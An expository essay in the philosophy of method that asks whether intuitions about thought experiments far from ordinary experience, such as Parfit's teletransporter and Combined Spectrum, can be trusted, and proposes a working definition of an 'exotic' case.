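# Can Intuitions About Cases Far From Ordinary Experience Be Trusted?

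## The argument against intuitions about strange cases

Philosophers often test a theory by describing a situation and asking what seems true of it. If the theory implies something else, they count that against it. Many of these situations involve things nobody has ever experienced, such as people who split in two, machines that copy a brain or beings that foresee every choice. Since at least the 1970s, some philosophers have doubted that judgments about such situations deserve much trust, however obvious they feel and however well trained the person making them. This doubt rests on a view about what makes ordinary judgment trustworthy.

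### Cases and intuitions

A case is a description of an actual or imagined situation about which someone asks for a judgment. Edouard Machery gives general readers a simple example in *Common sense is not a good guide to reality*. A woman sees a clock that reads 3:00 and concludes, correctly, that it is 3:00, but the clock is broken and reads 3:00 all day. Machery asks whether she knows what time it is.

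Most philosophers say that a woman who reads the correct time from a broken clock doesn't know what time it is. That judgment conflicts with an old theory on which knowledge is just true belief held for a good reason. Her belief is true, and looking at a clock is normally a good reason, so the theory counts her as knowing. If she doesn't know, the theory is false. Edmund Gettier made this style of objection famous in 1963. Testing a philosophical theory against judgments about actual or imagined cases is called the method of cases. The case doesn't have to happen, because the theory concerns what knowledge must be, and a single possible situation that it gets wrong is enough to refute it. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine discusses a similar case from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which someone believes that there is a fire over there, and says that a grant to stage the scene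 would be wasted because the lesson is already clear.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller on Earth who presses a green button. A scanner records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. A radio signal carries the record to Mars in three minutes, and a machine there builds a perfect copy out of new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button and still has the cut from that morning's shave. Parfit notes that readers of science fiction disagree about whether the traveller has gone to Mars or died. In a second version, a newer scanner leaves the original alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He can talk to his copy on Mars over a video link, and it now seems clear that the copy is someone else.

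Such stories separate things that normally go together, as PhilPapers' *Puzzle cases in personal identity* explains. One theory holds that a person lasts as long as enough of the same brain does, while a rival theory says it depends on continuity of memory and character. The two agree about practically everyone that anyone has ever met, because brains and memories separate only in cases like the teletransporter. The cases that could decide between theories are therefore often the ones least like ordinary life. According to the LSE Review of Books' review of *Philosophy Within its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery holds that the same features that make these cases useful also make judgments about them unreliable.

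A case is exotic if it is far from ordinary experience in a way that matters to the judgment we are asked to make. A case set on a space station might be exotic if we are asked where a dropped cup will end up, but it isn't if we are asked whether someone there did wrong by breaking a promise.

An intuition is a judgment about a case that is not drawn from explicit reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether such judgments form a special kind. David Lewis thought intuitions were simply opinions. George Bealer thought they were distinct conscious episodes in which something seems true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intuition* (2012) supports Bealer's view with an analogy to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one line still looks longer than the other even to someone who has measured both and found them equal. Similarly, a claim can still seem true to someone who no longer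 believes it. Machery, in a series of posts on The Brains Blog about the book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, denies that philosophical cases prompt any special state and compares the judgments to those people make while reading a newspaper or a novel. The argument below applies whichever of these views is right, because it concerns how often the judgments are true, whatever mental state produces them.

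### The argument in four steps

1. Everyday judgments are trustworthy because something ties them to the truth, such as experience of similar situations, correction after mistakes, or well-adapted heuristics (quick ways of answering a question that are usually but not always right).
2. That tie does not reach exotic cases.
3. Training does not supply a substitute.
4. So judgments about exotic cases should carry little weight, even when they come from experts.

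Intuitive judgments are easier to trust when people find out whether they were right. Psychologists who study decisions at work have found that experienced neonatal nurses can judge that an infant has sepsis without consciously weighing the evidence. These judgments have some value because the nurses have cared for many infants and learned, usually soon afterwards, which of them were ill. Judgments about knowledge are also corrected, though less neatly. Someone who says that Ann knows the door code learns that they were wrong when Ann enters the code she remembers and the door stays shut.

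Judgments about the teletransporter have no comparable support. Nobody has watched a person go through one and then learned whether that person survived. More experience might not help, either. Parfit's traveller is reassured by his wife, who has often made the trip and has nothing wrong with her. But if the machine had killed her and made a perfect copy, the copy would be just as healthy. Even if these machines were common, people who thought them deadly and people who thought them safe could disagree for centuries without experience showing either side to be wrong.

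Intuitions about exotic cases can occasionally be checked by other means, and their record isn't good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thought Experiments* (1996) gives one of the oldest examples. Lucretius argued that space is infinite by imagining a spear thrown at its edge. If the spear flies on, there was no edge there. If it bounces back, something beyond must have stopped it, and that thing is also in space. So space has no edge, and Lucretius concluded that it must be infinite. The last step seems safe because every finite stretch of ground that people walk across has an edge. Mathematicians later worked out how a space could be finite and have no edge, just as a circle has a finite length but no end point. One ancient mistake doesn't establish how often such judgments fail, but it does show that habits formed in fields and rooms can lead people to a confident wrong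 answer about something very different. Mathematics could expose that mistake, but it is hard to say what could expose a mistake about whether the traveller survives.

Machery suggests that intuitions become less trustworthy in philosophical cases because these cases separate features that usually occur together and that people rely on when they apply a concept. This is one of three "disturbing characteristics" he identifies in such cases. For example, a belief held for good reasons is usually not true by luck, so people rarely have to decide whether the good reasons or the luck matters more. In a reply to a reader on The Brains Blog, however, Machery writes that the source of the unreliability "is not fully clear" and that one can only speculate about it. The claim that intuitions are trustworthy in everyday cases but not in exotic ones is therefore partly a hypothesis about how minds work,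 and evidence could count against it.

The premise about training is meant to answer the expertise defense, which holds that trained philosophers' intuitions don't have the faults found in other people's. The nurse's case shows that training can greatly improve judgment, but she learned from outcomes. People in a seminar on personal identity have no outcomes to learn from, only the opinions of others who have read the same story.

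The argument also needs an unstated principle to get from its premises to its conclusion. It is enough to say that we should give a source of judgment less weight when we have positive reason to think it is working outside the range where it came to be trusted. A cook, for example, can ignore the reading of a kitchen thermometer left in a furnace without first proving the reading wrong. The argument does not need the stronger principle that nobody may trust a source until another source has confirmed it. Under that principle, the other source would need confirming too, and so on without end, so we could not trust perception or memory any more than intuition. The encyclopedia's entry on intuition rejects one sceptical argument for this reason.

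### How far the conclusion reaches

A judgment that carries little weight may still be true. Suppose someone is undecided on a yes-or-no question and hears the answer of a judge who is right 90 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. The listener should become 90 percent confident in the judge's answer. If the judge is right only 55 percent of the time, the listener's confidence should hardly change. The listener has no reason to believe the opposite in either situation, because the judge is still right more often than wrong. The four steps don't imply that intuitions about exotic cases are wrong more often than right. A person can therefore accept the argument and still think that the traveller dies, provided that the belief rests on something better than how the story strikes them.

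Machery's argument doesn't cast doubt on ordinary judgment either. A reader of his blog posts worried that it might undermine thoughts like "if I had packed a lunch today, I wouldn't be snacking so much," which people can know to be true even though they concern situations that never happened. Machery agreed, and limited his doubt to far-fetched claims about what is possible or necessary. But as Herman Cappelen points out in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, if judgments about philosophical cases are just everyday judgments, and everyday judgments are mostly fine, Machery has to explain what is wrong with the philosophical ones. The fault has to lie in the cases. The London Review of Books, in its review of *Philosophy within Its Proper Bounds*, sums up Machery's answer by saying that the method "takes our ordinary power of judgment into extraordinary realms."

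Machery's conclusion is stricter than the fourth step above. In a review of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Margot Strohminger quotes him as saying that philosophers ought to suspend judgment about a philosophical case unless they know that it elicits reliable judgments. She objects that Machery's own argument may not meet this standard, since he has to judge, for example, whether the effects found in surveys are large enough to threaten reliability, and his definition of a case is broad enough to cover actual surveys. The four-step argument is less vulnerable to this objection because its premises concern what experience actual people have had and how they acquired their skills, which can be investigated with ordinary evidence.

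The argument also applies to fewer cases than Machery's doubts, which extend to Gettier's cases. People do come across stopped clocks, and they sometimes discover that they were right about the time by luck, so someone could accept all four steps and still keep the judgment about the clock.

### Quine, Dennett and Wilkes

W. V. Quine stated the doubt in 1972, in a remark about personal identity that Parfit quotes. Quine accepted that science fiction can be useful in philosophy but wondered whether philosophers respected its limits. He wrote that asking what sameness of person logically requires in unprecedented circumstances suggests that words have "some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with." People use the phrase "same person" to settle who owes a debt or who committed a crime, and in those disputes nobody has to choose between an original and a copy. If past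 use never fixed what the phrase means for teletransported travellers, there may be no correct answer about them, which is a deeper problem than unreliable intuitions.

Parfit replied that the criticism might be fair if people had no reactions to such stories, but that the stories arouse strong beliefs in most readers, and these beliefs are about themselves, not about words. This is true, but it does little to restore the reactions as evidence. A strong reaction shows what someone believes, and Parfit went on to argue that some of these beliefs are false. The four-step argument applies only when a reaction is used as evidence of what survival really involves, so it doesn't count against using imaginary cases to find out what people assume about themselves. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) later accepted some of another philosopher's objections to bizarre examples.

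Daniel Dennett objected to the way authors tell these stories. In 1980 he coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment that leads its audience to a particular conclusion by steering their attention. He was criticizing John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols so well that outsiders think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. Because the person still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett answered that a program able to do this would need memory, knowledge of the world and a great deal else, and that the story encourages readers to ignore all of this and judge a far simpler system than the one under discussion. He nonetheless admitted to loving intuition pumps, and in *Elbow Room* (1984) he praised them for directing attention to what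 matters.

Dennett also showed how easily a thought experiment can be changed to support the opposite conclusion. In a well-known case of Frank Jackson's, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life among black, white and grey things. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like, so the physical facts seem to leave something out. In Dennett's version, someone hands Mary a bright blue banana. She knows that bananas are yellow, and knowing everything physical about colour vision lets her recognize that this one is the wrong colour. The encyclopedia's entry on thought experiments rates the two versions about equally persuasive, though people resist Dennett's conclusion more. Neither verdict looks like good evidence on its own, because no reader has much idea what it would be like to know *everything* physical about colour.

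Kathleen Wilkes (1988) made the most sustained early attack in *Real People*. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017), an article critical of her position, sets out her reasoning in detail. Wilkes held that a thought experiment, like a laboratory experiment, should change the factor under study and keep everything else as it is in the real world. Stories about people who divide or swap brains don't meet this standard because they leave out almost everything about the society and biology in which such things happen. Readers fill the gaps differently and so reach different verdicts. Wilkes took that disagreement as a sign of the missing background.

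She then posed a dilemma. If readers imagine the story in the actual world, the procedure is biologically impossible. If they imagine it in some other world, so much else may have changed that "we do not know what we would want to say about anything." That is surely too strong, since readers of fantasy novels can easily tell which characters are liars. But Wilkes needs only the weaker claim that people can't judge reliably when the missing background includes whatever normally guides the judgment in question. This is plausible for cases in which people divide. Biological facts depend on one another, so a creature that could split down the middle would differ from a human being in many other ways that no story describes.

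Wilkes proposed giving up the fantasies and studying real scientific cases, which she thought were just as challenging. But some of the imagined agents that now figure in arguments about rational choice and machine intelligence have no real counterparts to study. The perfect predictor always foresees correctly what a person will choose. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, and no computer could run it. The superintelligent optimizer is a machine, far more capable than any human, that pursues a single goal as fully as it can.

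## What makes a case too far from ordinary experience

Strangeness alone doesn't make a case hard to judge. *Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood 2017) describes a large seven-legged creature with a snout that waddles out of a spaceship and asks the way to the nearest library. It wants to understand the culture behind a television series that its planet has begun to receive. Nobody has met anything like this creature, but almost everyone can say that it would be wrong to kill and eat it just to find out how it tastes, and the answer doesn't feel like a guess. An argument against trusting intuitions about exotic cases would be a bad one if it rejected this judgment too, so it needs to explain which kinds of distance from ordinary life make intuitions unreliable.

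### Five kinds of distance

A case can be rare without being too far from ordinary experience. Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, imagine two people who fall ill on the same day and read, in the same copy of the *New York Times* in the same doctor's waiting room, that Clinton lost the election. The coincidence is unlikely, but both people plainly know who lost. Almost any event is improbable if described in enough detail, so if our judgment failed whenever something improbable happened, we could hardly function.

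Other cases break the laws of nature. This is often harmless. If a talking fox with crumbs on its whiskers denies eating the cheese, readers can still tell that it lied. It becomes a problem when the broken law affects what readers have to judge. *Embracing complexity*, an article on bioethics, gives the example of a human being whose arms reach from one end of India to the other. Readers may picture this differently, or fail to picture it at all. And if someone asked whether such a person trespasses by resting an arm across a thousand gardens, the answer would depend on how property rules had changed in a country with such people.

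Extreme quantities cause a different problem. Anyone can tell that a trillion headaches are more than a billion. It is much harder to judge whether a trillion headaches would be worse than one early death, because nobody has ever felt the difference between a billion and a trillion of anything. A person who tries to picture either number probably pictures the same large crowd.

Cases can also separate things that go together in life, or combine things that never occur together. In *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, Dixon (2024) discusses Robert Nozick's experience machine, in which someone can choose to plug permanently into a virtual world of immense pleasure and will forget having made the choice. Pleasure usually comes from something, such as a friend's company or a finished piece of work, but the machine provides it without the friend or the work. Parfit's traveller, who talks to his own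 copy over a video link, is an example of the second kind, because two people remember the same childhood from the inside.

Finally, an author can give a character knowledge that nobody could have. For example, a bystander on a bridge knows for certain that pushing a heavy man onto the track will stop a runaway train and save the people ahead. Readers who say that pushing him is wrong may still be influenced by doubt that it would work, and they can't easily tell whether they are.

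Readers may also struggle to accept a stipulation that someone is free of a particular error. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although once Tuesday arrives he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit expected readers to find these preferences irrational, and stipulated that the man has no false beliefs about personal identity. Stoner and Swartwood, drawing on work by Sharon Street, doubt that readers can keep to this stipulation. On Monday the man treats his Tuesday self rather as one might treat a stranger, so readers may judge him irrational because he seems callous toward someone he doesn't recognize as himself.

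Stoner and Swartwood blame the difficulty of imagining the man's point of view, and they point out that real life can present the same difficulty. Most Americans today would struggle to imagine the perspective of someone born into slavery, as many real people were. So how far a case is from ordinary experience depends partly on who is judging it.

### Machery's disturbing characteristics

Machery identifies three disturbing characteristics that can occur across these kinds of distance. A case may be unusual, it may separate properties that normally go together, or it may entangle irrelevant narrative detail with what readers have to judge.

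Machery defines unusualness in several ways. Dixon quotes two definitions from *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*. The first counts a situation as unusual if people either encounter it infrequently or rarely read about it, and the second if it occurs infrequently. Cappelen quotes a third, which counts a situation as unusual if people rarely meet it, whether in experience or from description. Dragons are unusual under the first two definitions, because no dragon has ever existed or been encountered. The third gives no reason to call them unusual, because children often read about them.

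Jonathan Weinberg, whom Hawke and Schoonen quote, suggests a better measure: how often people *evaluate* situations of a given kind while knowing the relevant facts. Many people have glanced at a stopped clock, but far fewer have later learned that it had stopped and happened to show the right time, and then asked themselves whether they had known the time. This measure fits the four-step argument well, because experience can only improve judgments that people have had occasion to make.

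The second characteristic, which Hawke and Schoonen call atypicality, is that a case separates features that normally occur together. Jonathan Lewis, in a 2018 review of Machery's book, gives the example of physical violence, which in everyday life usually does more harm than good. In the story of the man on the bridge, pushing him would be violent but would save several lives.

Machery blames bad judgments on cases that separate properties that normally occur together, but Hawke and Schoonen reply that some of these separations are harmless. A woman who reads a careful weather forecast may have excellent reasons to believe that it will rain, and then it stays dry. Good reasons normally go with truth, and here they don't, but nobody hesitates to say that she didn't know it would rain. Her belief was false, which is enough to rule out knowledge. Separating properties therefore seems to impair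 judgment only when none of the features left in the story settles the question by itself.

Entanglement occurs when details that only make a story vivid affect the verdict. It is hard to guard against because deciding which details only add colour may require the knowledge the case was meant to supply. In a story by Judith Thomson, a Society of Music Lovers kidnaps someone and connects them to the bloodstream of a famous violinist, who will die unless they stay connected for nine months. Thomson used it to argue that a right to life doesn't include a right to use another person's body. A reader must already have a view about what matters morally to tell whether the kidnapping only adds colour or is what makes it permissible to disconnect.

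But entanglement affects everyday judgment too. Hawke and Schoonen note that someone who likes Sam, and likes the newspaper Sam is reading, may be quicker to credit Sam with knowledge. A quarrel over a garden fence can contain as much distracting detail as a story set on Mars. Entanglement causes errors, but it isn't a measure of how far a case is from ordinary experience, so a definition of an exotic case can leave it out.

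### Whether philosophy can avoid such cases

Machery thinks these characteristics are no accident, because rival theories tend to agree about ordinary cases. This is true of theories of the good life as well as theories of personal identity. Hedonism holds that only pleasure makes a life go well, while a rival theory holds that a life goes well when the person's desires are satisfied. In ordinary life people mostly enjoy getting what they want, so more or less the same lives go well on both theories. As Dixon explains, the theories differ about the experience machine, because people typically want to live in the real world and achieve things there, and no amount of simulated pleasure satisfies that desire.

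Machery compares this with science, where natural events seldom discriminate between theories, so researchers have to create artificial conditions. The comparison explains why philosophers look for strange cases. But unlike physicists, philosophers running a thought experiment can't observe what happens under the conditions they set up. They have to rely on the same human judgment whose reliability in such cases is in doubt.

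Several critics think Machery overstates philosophers' need for such cases. Jonathan Lewis objects that Machery gives no evidence that people agree about everyday situations. If they disagreed there too, the contrast between everyday and philosophical cases would be weaker. Cappelen objects that Machery's claim about what philosophy has to do covers an enormous number of papers and arguments, and that Machery should have shown it text by text. He adds that it is a claim about what philosophy *must* be like, and Machery says philosophers can't establish claims of that kind.

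Strohminger describes a way to learn necessary truths without considering strange cases. Someone who knows that a claim is true, and that it is necessary if true, can infer that it is necessary. Her example is the law of noncontradiction, that a statement and its denial can't both be true. The method is sound, but it is less clear how it would help with survival, because its first step requires a truth about actual people that only one of the rival theories implies, and the rival theories agree about practically every actual person.

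The general claim that philosophy cannot avoid exotic cases is too strong. When ordinary cases can't decide between two theories, a philosopher can argue on other grounds, such as how well each theory fits with everything else we know.

### Orange elephants

Cappelen's main objection is that unusual cases are often easy to judge. Orange elephants don't exist, but people have no trouble judging that one in a story is small, ill, or running fast. He argues that if unusualness made judgments unreliable, these judgments would be unreliable, and they obviously aren't.

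Machery anticipated this objection. In his book, he grants that a lie is still a lie in the world of *Game of Thrones*, and that someone adding up pink elephants is no more likely to make a mistake than someone adding up chairs. The colour of the elephants, he writes, is not "germane" to getting the sum right. On this reply, unusual features make a judgment less reliable only when they are germane to it.

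Cappelen answers that Machery never explains what "germane" means, and that the obvious meaning gives the wrong result. Suppose two pink elephants, one orange elephant and one grey elephant are in a room, and seven more orange elephants walk in. Nobody finds it difficult to work out that there are now eight orange elephants in the room, even though colour is clearly germane to the question of how many are orange.

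This defeats the reply as Machery worded it, but a small repair seems possible. An unusual feature does harm when the answer depends on it in a way that people have had no practice in judging, which is roughly what Machery needed "germane" to mean. The elephants are new, but how the answer depends on their colour is familiar, because people often sort and count things like socks, cars and playing cards by colour. Nobody has had practice in working out how survival depends on copying, as the teletransporter case requires.

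Cappelen also finds a paradox in Machery's position. Machery is confident that the cases philosophers discuss are unusual. But if unusualness makes judgment unreliable, how can he reliably judge which cases are unusual? Cappelen suggests he would have to distinguish ordinary unusual cases from unusually unusual ones, which sounds hopeless.

I think the paradox is easier to escape than that suggests. A doctor can correctly recognize that she has never seen a rash like this one without knowing what is causing it. She only has to compare it with the rashes she remembers, while diagnosing it would take experience she doesn't have. Machery can likewise be reliable about whether people have had practice with a kind of case, even if nobody is reliable about the verdict.

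Borderline cases are more of a problem. Dixon describes someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Dixon can't tell whether this case has what Machery calls disturbing characteristics, because Machery defines them too imprecisely.

Machery (2020) argues in *Responses to Herman Cappelen and Jennifer Nado* that even if Cappelen were right about unusualness, and his arguments extended to the other two characteristics, this would only show that Machery had failed to identify the features that make judgments unreliable, not that there are no such features. That is correct. But experimenters have tested only some philosophical cases, and in the same article Machery uses these disturbing characteristics to extend their results to every other case that shares them. If he has picked the wrong characteristics, the results for the tested cases stand, but he can no longer say which untested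 cases have the same fault.

### A strange case made of ordinary parts

Hawke and Schoonen test Machery's characteristics on a story about Paul Jones. His wife Mary is usually home by six, but it is ten o'clock and she isn't answering her phone. Paul rings some local hospitals. Someone at University Hospital tells him that a Mary Jones came in that evening after a car crash, with serious but not life-threatening injuries, and he rushes out to drive there. The patient is a different woman with the same name. But Paul's wife had a heart attack as she left work and is being treated a few miles away at Metropolitan Hospital.

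Paul believes, correctly and with good reason, that his wife is in hospital. Most philosophers, and large majorities of the people surveyed in many countries, say that he doesn't know it. The story seems unusual, and Paul's justified true belief lacks the connection with the facts that such beliefs normally have. By Machery's criteria, the case ought to be disturbing.

Hawke and Schoonen divide the story in two. In the first part, Paul rings the hospital and hears about a stranger who shares his wife's name. He learns nothing about his wife from the call, although it is reasonable of him to think he does. In the second part, Paul's wife has a heart attack and goes to Metropolitan Hospital. If he believes that she is in hospital, his belief is true. Both judgments are easy, and together they give the verdict on the whole story.

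This reasoning may have a gap. Someone who reads only the first part may assume that Paul's wife is safe, and may deny that he knows she is in hospital only because they think his belief is false. The second part would then remove the reason for their answer. Hawke and Schoonen close the gap with a more ordinary example. Ann asks Bob whether Carol eats meat, meaning Carol Jones. Bob thinks she means Carol Smith and says that Carol is vegetarian. Ann hasn't learned whether Carol Jones eats meat, because Bob had no information about her to pass on. One can see this without having any idea whether Carol Jones eats meat. Likewise, the hospital's records had no information about Paul's wife to pass on.

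A case can be hard to judge even when its elements are ordinary. Stoner and Swartwood discuss a story of Parfit's in which a parent and child are trapped in collapsing wreckage. The parent could save the child by using another victim, Black, as a shield without her consent, which would destroy one of her legs. The parent could also survive by destroying Black's other leg, but thinks that this would be wrong, and so saves only the child. Parfit expected readers to judge that the parent acts wrongly but doesn't treat Black merely as a means. Stoner and Swartwood cannot say whether the act is wrong, and they complain that the story is complicated and omits relevant information, such as Black's reasons for refusing.

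The wreckage case is difficult because the verdict on one part can change with another, although nothing in it is physically impossible or even looks very exotic. Whether the parent treats Black merely as a means may depend on what the parent gives up for her sake, so one can't judge the injury first and add the sacrifice afterwards. One can judge the parts of Paul's story separately, because he learned nothing about his wife from the call, wherever she was. Combining easy parts is safe when the verdict on each would stand whatever the others were like.

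### Parfit's Combined Spectrum

Parfit's Combined Spectrum doesn't divide up so neatly. *The Impact of Underdetermination on the Philosophical Method of Cases* (Seifert 2015) describes a scientist with a panel of switches. Each switch he flips makes the person who wakes up a little less like the one who went to sleep, and a little more like the film star Greta Garbo, in both body and mind. If he flips none, the person wakes up as usual. If he flips them all, he destroys the person's brain and body and makes a perfect replica of Garbo out of new matter. By flipping only some, he can produce any mixture in between.

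Parfit's target is a belief he thought most people hold without noticing it. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) writes that most of us are inclined to believe that our identity must be determinate in all conceivable cases, so that there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether some future person will be me. But the person survives at one end of the spectrum and doesn't at the other. If there is always an answer, then one switch somewhere in between must decide whether the person survives, although it changes almost nothing. Parfit found that incredible and concluded that in some of the middle cases there is no answer.

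That conclusion is also hard to believe, as Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), a set of class notes, explains. Suppose the person who wakes up sees a white room. If it is indeterminate whether that person is me, then it is indeterminate whether I see a white room. But surely I either see it or I don't.

Many people therefore find all of the following obvious: they would survive at the near end, they wouldn't survive at the far end, no single switch could decide the matter, and there is always an answer. These four judgments can't all be true, so at least one thing that seems obvious to these people is false, even if we don't know which. Heaps of sand raise a similar puzzle, since removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't one. But few people mind admitting that there is sometimes no answer about whether something is a heap, while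 most find it much harder to accept this about whether they will be alive.

Machery's characteristics fit the Spectrum only partly. The middle cases are unusual, but they don't separate body from mind, because the switches change both together. Parfit first presents two simpler spectra that do separate them, one changing only the mind and the other only the body. According to Pomona College's *Parfit’s combined spectrum*, each of these leads people to think that the person at the far end would still be the same person. The Combined Spectrum adds a *degree* of connection that ordinary life doesn't offer, since nobody has woken up half connected to the person they were the night before. A woman of eighty may have little in common with the child she was at five, but she changed over thousands of days and kept nearly everything on each of them.

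We also can't work out what to say about the middle of the Spectrum from its two ends. In the middle, half of the memories remain, which is some reason to say that the person has survived, and half are gone, which is some reason to deny it. Neither reason is decisive in the way the uninformative phone call was in Paul's case, and no one has had practice weighing the two against each other.

Seifert reports that the cases at the ends are easy to imagine but that intuition begins to fail in the middle. He also doubts whether the middle cases are possible, since the story assumes that a scientist can replace tiny pieces of a mind one at a time. It is hard to see how someone could acquire one of Garbo's memories of a film set without also acquiring some of her beliefs about films, her colleagues and herself. This doubt is separate from the one about intuition, because even if the procedure worked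 perfectly, people would still have to decide whether anyone had survived it.

Gendler (1999), in *Exceptional persons*, offers an explanation of why such decisions go wrong. The critical paper *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity* summarizes her as arguing that people in everyday life judge whether someone is the same person by features that don't actually make him the same person. This does no harm in actual cases but leads to mistakes about imaginary ones. People recognize a neighbour by his face, voice and habits, for example. He could lose all three in an accident and still be the same man, so they can't be what makes him who he is. But they accompany him so reliably that judging by them almost always works. In a story that divides them among several bodies, people can go on judging by the same signs without noticing that they are no longer reliable.

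The critical paper argues that Gendler mishandles the central case she uses to illustrate the problem. That weakens her support for the general point, although the point doesn't obviously depend on one example. A deeper worry is that her explanation assumes that something makes a person the same person in imaginary cases. If Parfit is right about the middle of the Spectrum, people who give a verdict there are wrong to think that there is anything for the signs to indicate, rather than wrong in how they read the signs.

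### A working definition

Hawke and Schoonen themselves set aside a class of "exotic" cases, and accept that a version of Machery's doubt may hold for these. They take most of them to be remote possibilities, such as philosophical zombies, which are physically just like people but have no conscious experience. But remoteness is a poor test if it means being very unlike the actual world, because the snouted visitor is remote and easy to judge. The following definition is closer to what makes a case hard to judge.

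*A case is exotic, for a particular question and a particular group of people, if the answer depends on facts whose bearing on that question those people have had little or no occasion to judge, and they can't work out the answer from simpler judgments that they do have occasion to make.*

To apply this test, one can ask which facts the answer depends on. Whether it would be wrong to kill the seven-legged visitor just to taste it depends not on its legs but on its being peaceful, curious and able to talk. People have dealt with creatures with those traits all their lives, so the case isn't exotic for that question. The same spaceship story would become exotic if two such visitors merged into one and someone asked which of them had survived.

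The definition also allows for degrees. Nobody has used an experience machine, but people sometimes wonder whether a man who never discovers that his friends despise him is as well off as he feels. That gives them a little practice in judging pleasure that rests on an illusion, so the machine is less exotic than the middle of Parfit's Spectrum. A case with nothing fantastic in it can also be exotic. The parent in the wreckage may be an example, unless learning more about Black's reasons would make the answer clear.

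## Why everyday judgment can be trusted and what strange cases take away

Practice makes neonatal nurses better at recognizing sick infants, but someone who has picked stocks for thirty years may be no better at it than a beginner. People lack practice with exotic cases, and how much that matters depends on what practice does for judgment and on whether anything else keeps everyday judgments accurate.

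### What experience teaches

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts with excellent intuitions. When they tried to work out where they disagreed, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they found that they mostly agreed.

In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein accept Herbert Simon's account, on which skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information provides the answer. This works only if the environment contains valid cues, which are features with a stable relationship to whatever the judge wants to know. The judge also needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

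Commanders of fire crews meet both conditions. Burning buildings probably give some warning before they collapse, and commanders see a lot of fires. Klein and his colleagues expected commanders to compare two options, but found they usually considered only one. They imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind and used it unless they spotted a problem. Neonatal nurses meet the conditions too. At first they couldn't explain how they knew an infant had an infection. Researchers who asked about particular incidents found cues that the medical literature hadn't yet described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on what she had learned from adult patients would sometimes have been wrong.

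Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease and his predictions usually came true.

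The teletransporter offers no feedback about survival, and Kahneman and Klein give a reason to doubt that long experience of ordinary people carries over to it. They describe firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has unexpected damage. The crew may know a great deal about fires, but they have had no chance to learn how long such a building will stand. Even experts are normally better at some tasks in their field than at others. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. So being good at recognizing a friend after ten years apart doesn't imply being good at judging which of two copies, if either, is that friend.

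Feeling sure of a judgment is weak evidence that it's right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each of them and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were practically worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People can also feel sure of a wrong answer to a simple sum. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, and about half the students at universities like MIT and Harvard get it wrong.

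According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence in a judgment often depends much more on how well their information fits together than on how good it is. A thought experiment is a short story with most distracting details removed, so the remaining details usually fit together very well. Readers would therefore tend to feel sure of their verdicts even if the verdicts were false.

### Two rules of thumb

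Many everyday judgments don't depend on training like a nurse's. In *Heuristics*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023) argues that many of the verdicts philosophers use to test theories come from heuristics that people apply without noticing. Sniffing food to check whether it has gone bad is a heuristic that people do notice. It is quick and usually works, but it misses spoiled food that doesn't smell bad.

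In one of Williamson's examples, Mary is in London when a man whistles at her, and she takes a step towards him and slaps him. Asked where she was when she slapped him, practically anyone would say London, although the reader is only told she was there before she took the step. She could have stepped out of London, but readers ignore that possibility because one step seems too small to matter, and they are nearly always right to. Williamson calls this the persistence heuristic and sums it up as "Small changes don't matter." Without it, people would have to keep checking whether yesterday's president was still in office. They stop relying on it when they are alerted to a nearby boundary, for example by learning that Mary lives on the very edge of the city.

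Words like "heap" have no obvious boundary, so people may not notice where the heuristic fails. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap. Taking one away is a small change, so 9,999 grains make a heap too, and so do 9,998. After 9,999 such steps, a single grain makes a heap, which is obviously false. The heuristic could lead to this conclusion by being wrong about only one step. This rarely matters in ordinary life, because people seldom apply the heuristic thousands of times in a row to the same thing.

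Parfit invites readers to do something very similar with the switches in his Combined Spectrum. Even if there were a sharp line somewhere along the Spectrum, people who rely on the persistence heuristic would find it incredible that one switch could matter so much, just as they would for heaps. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence that there is no such line, and Parfit needs another reason to think the middle cases have no answer.

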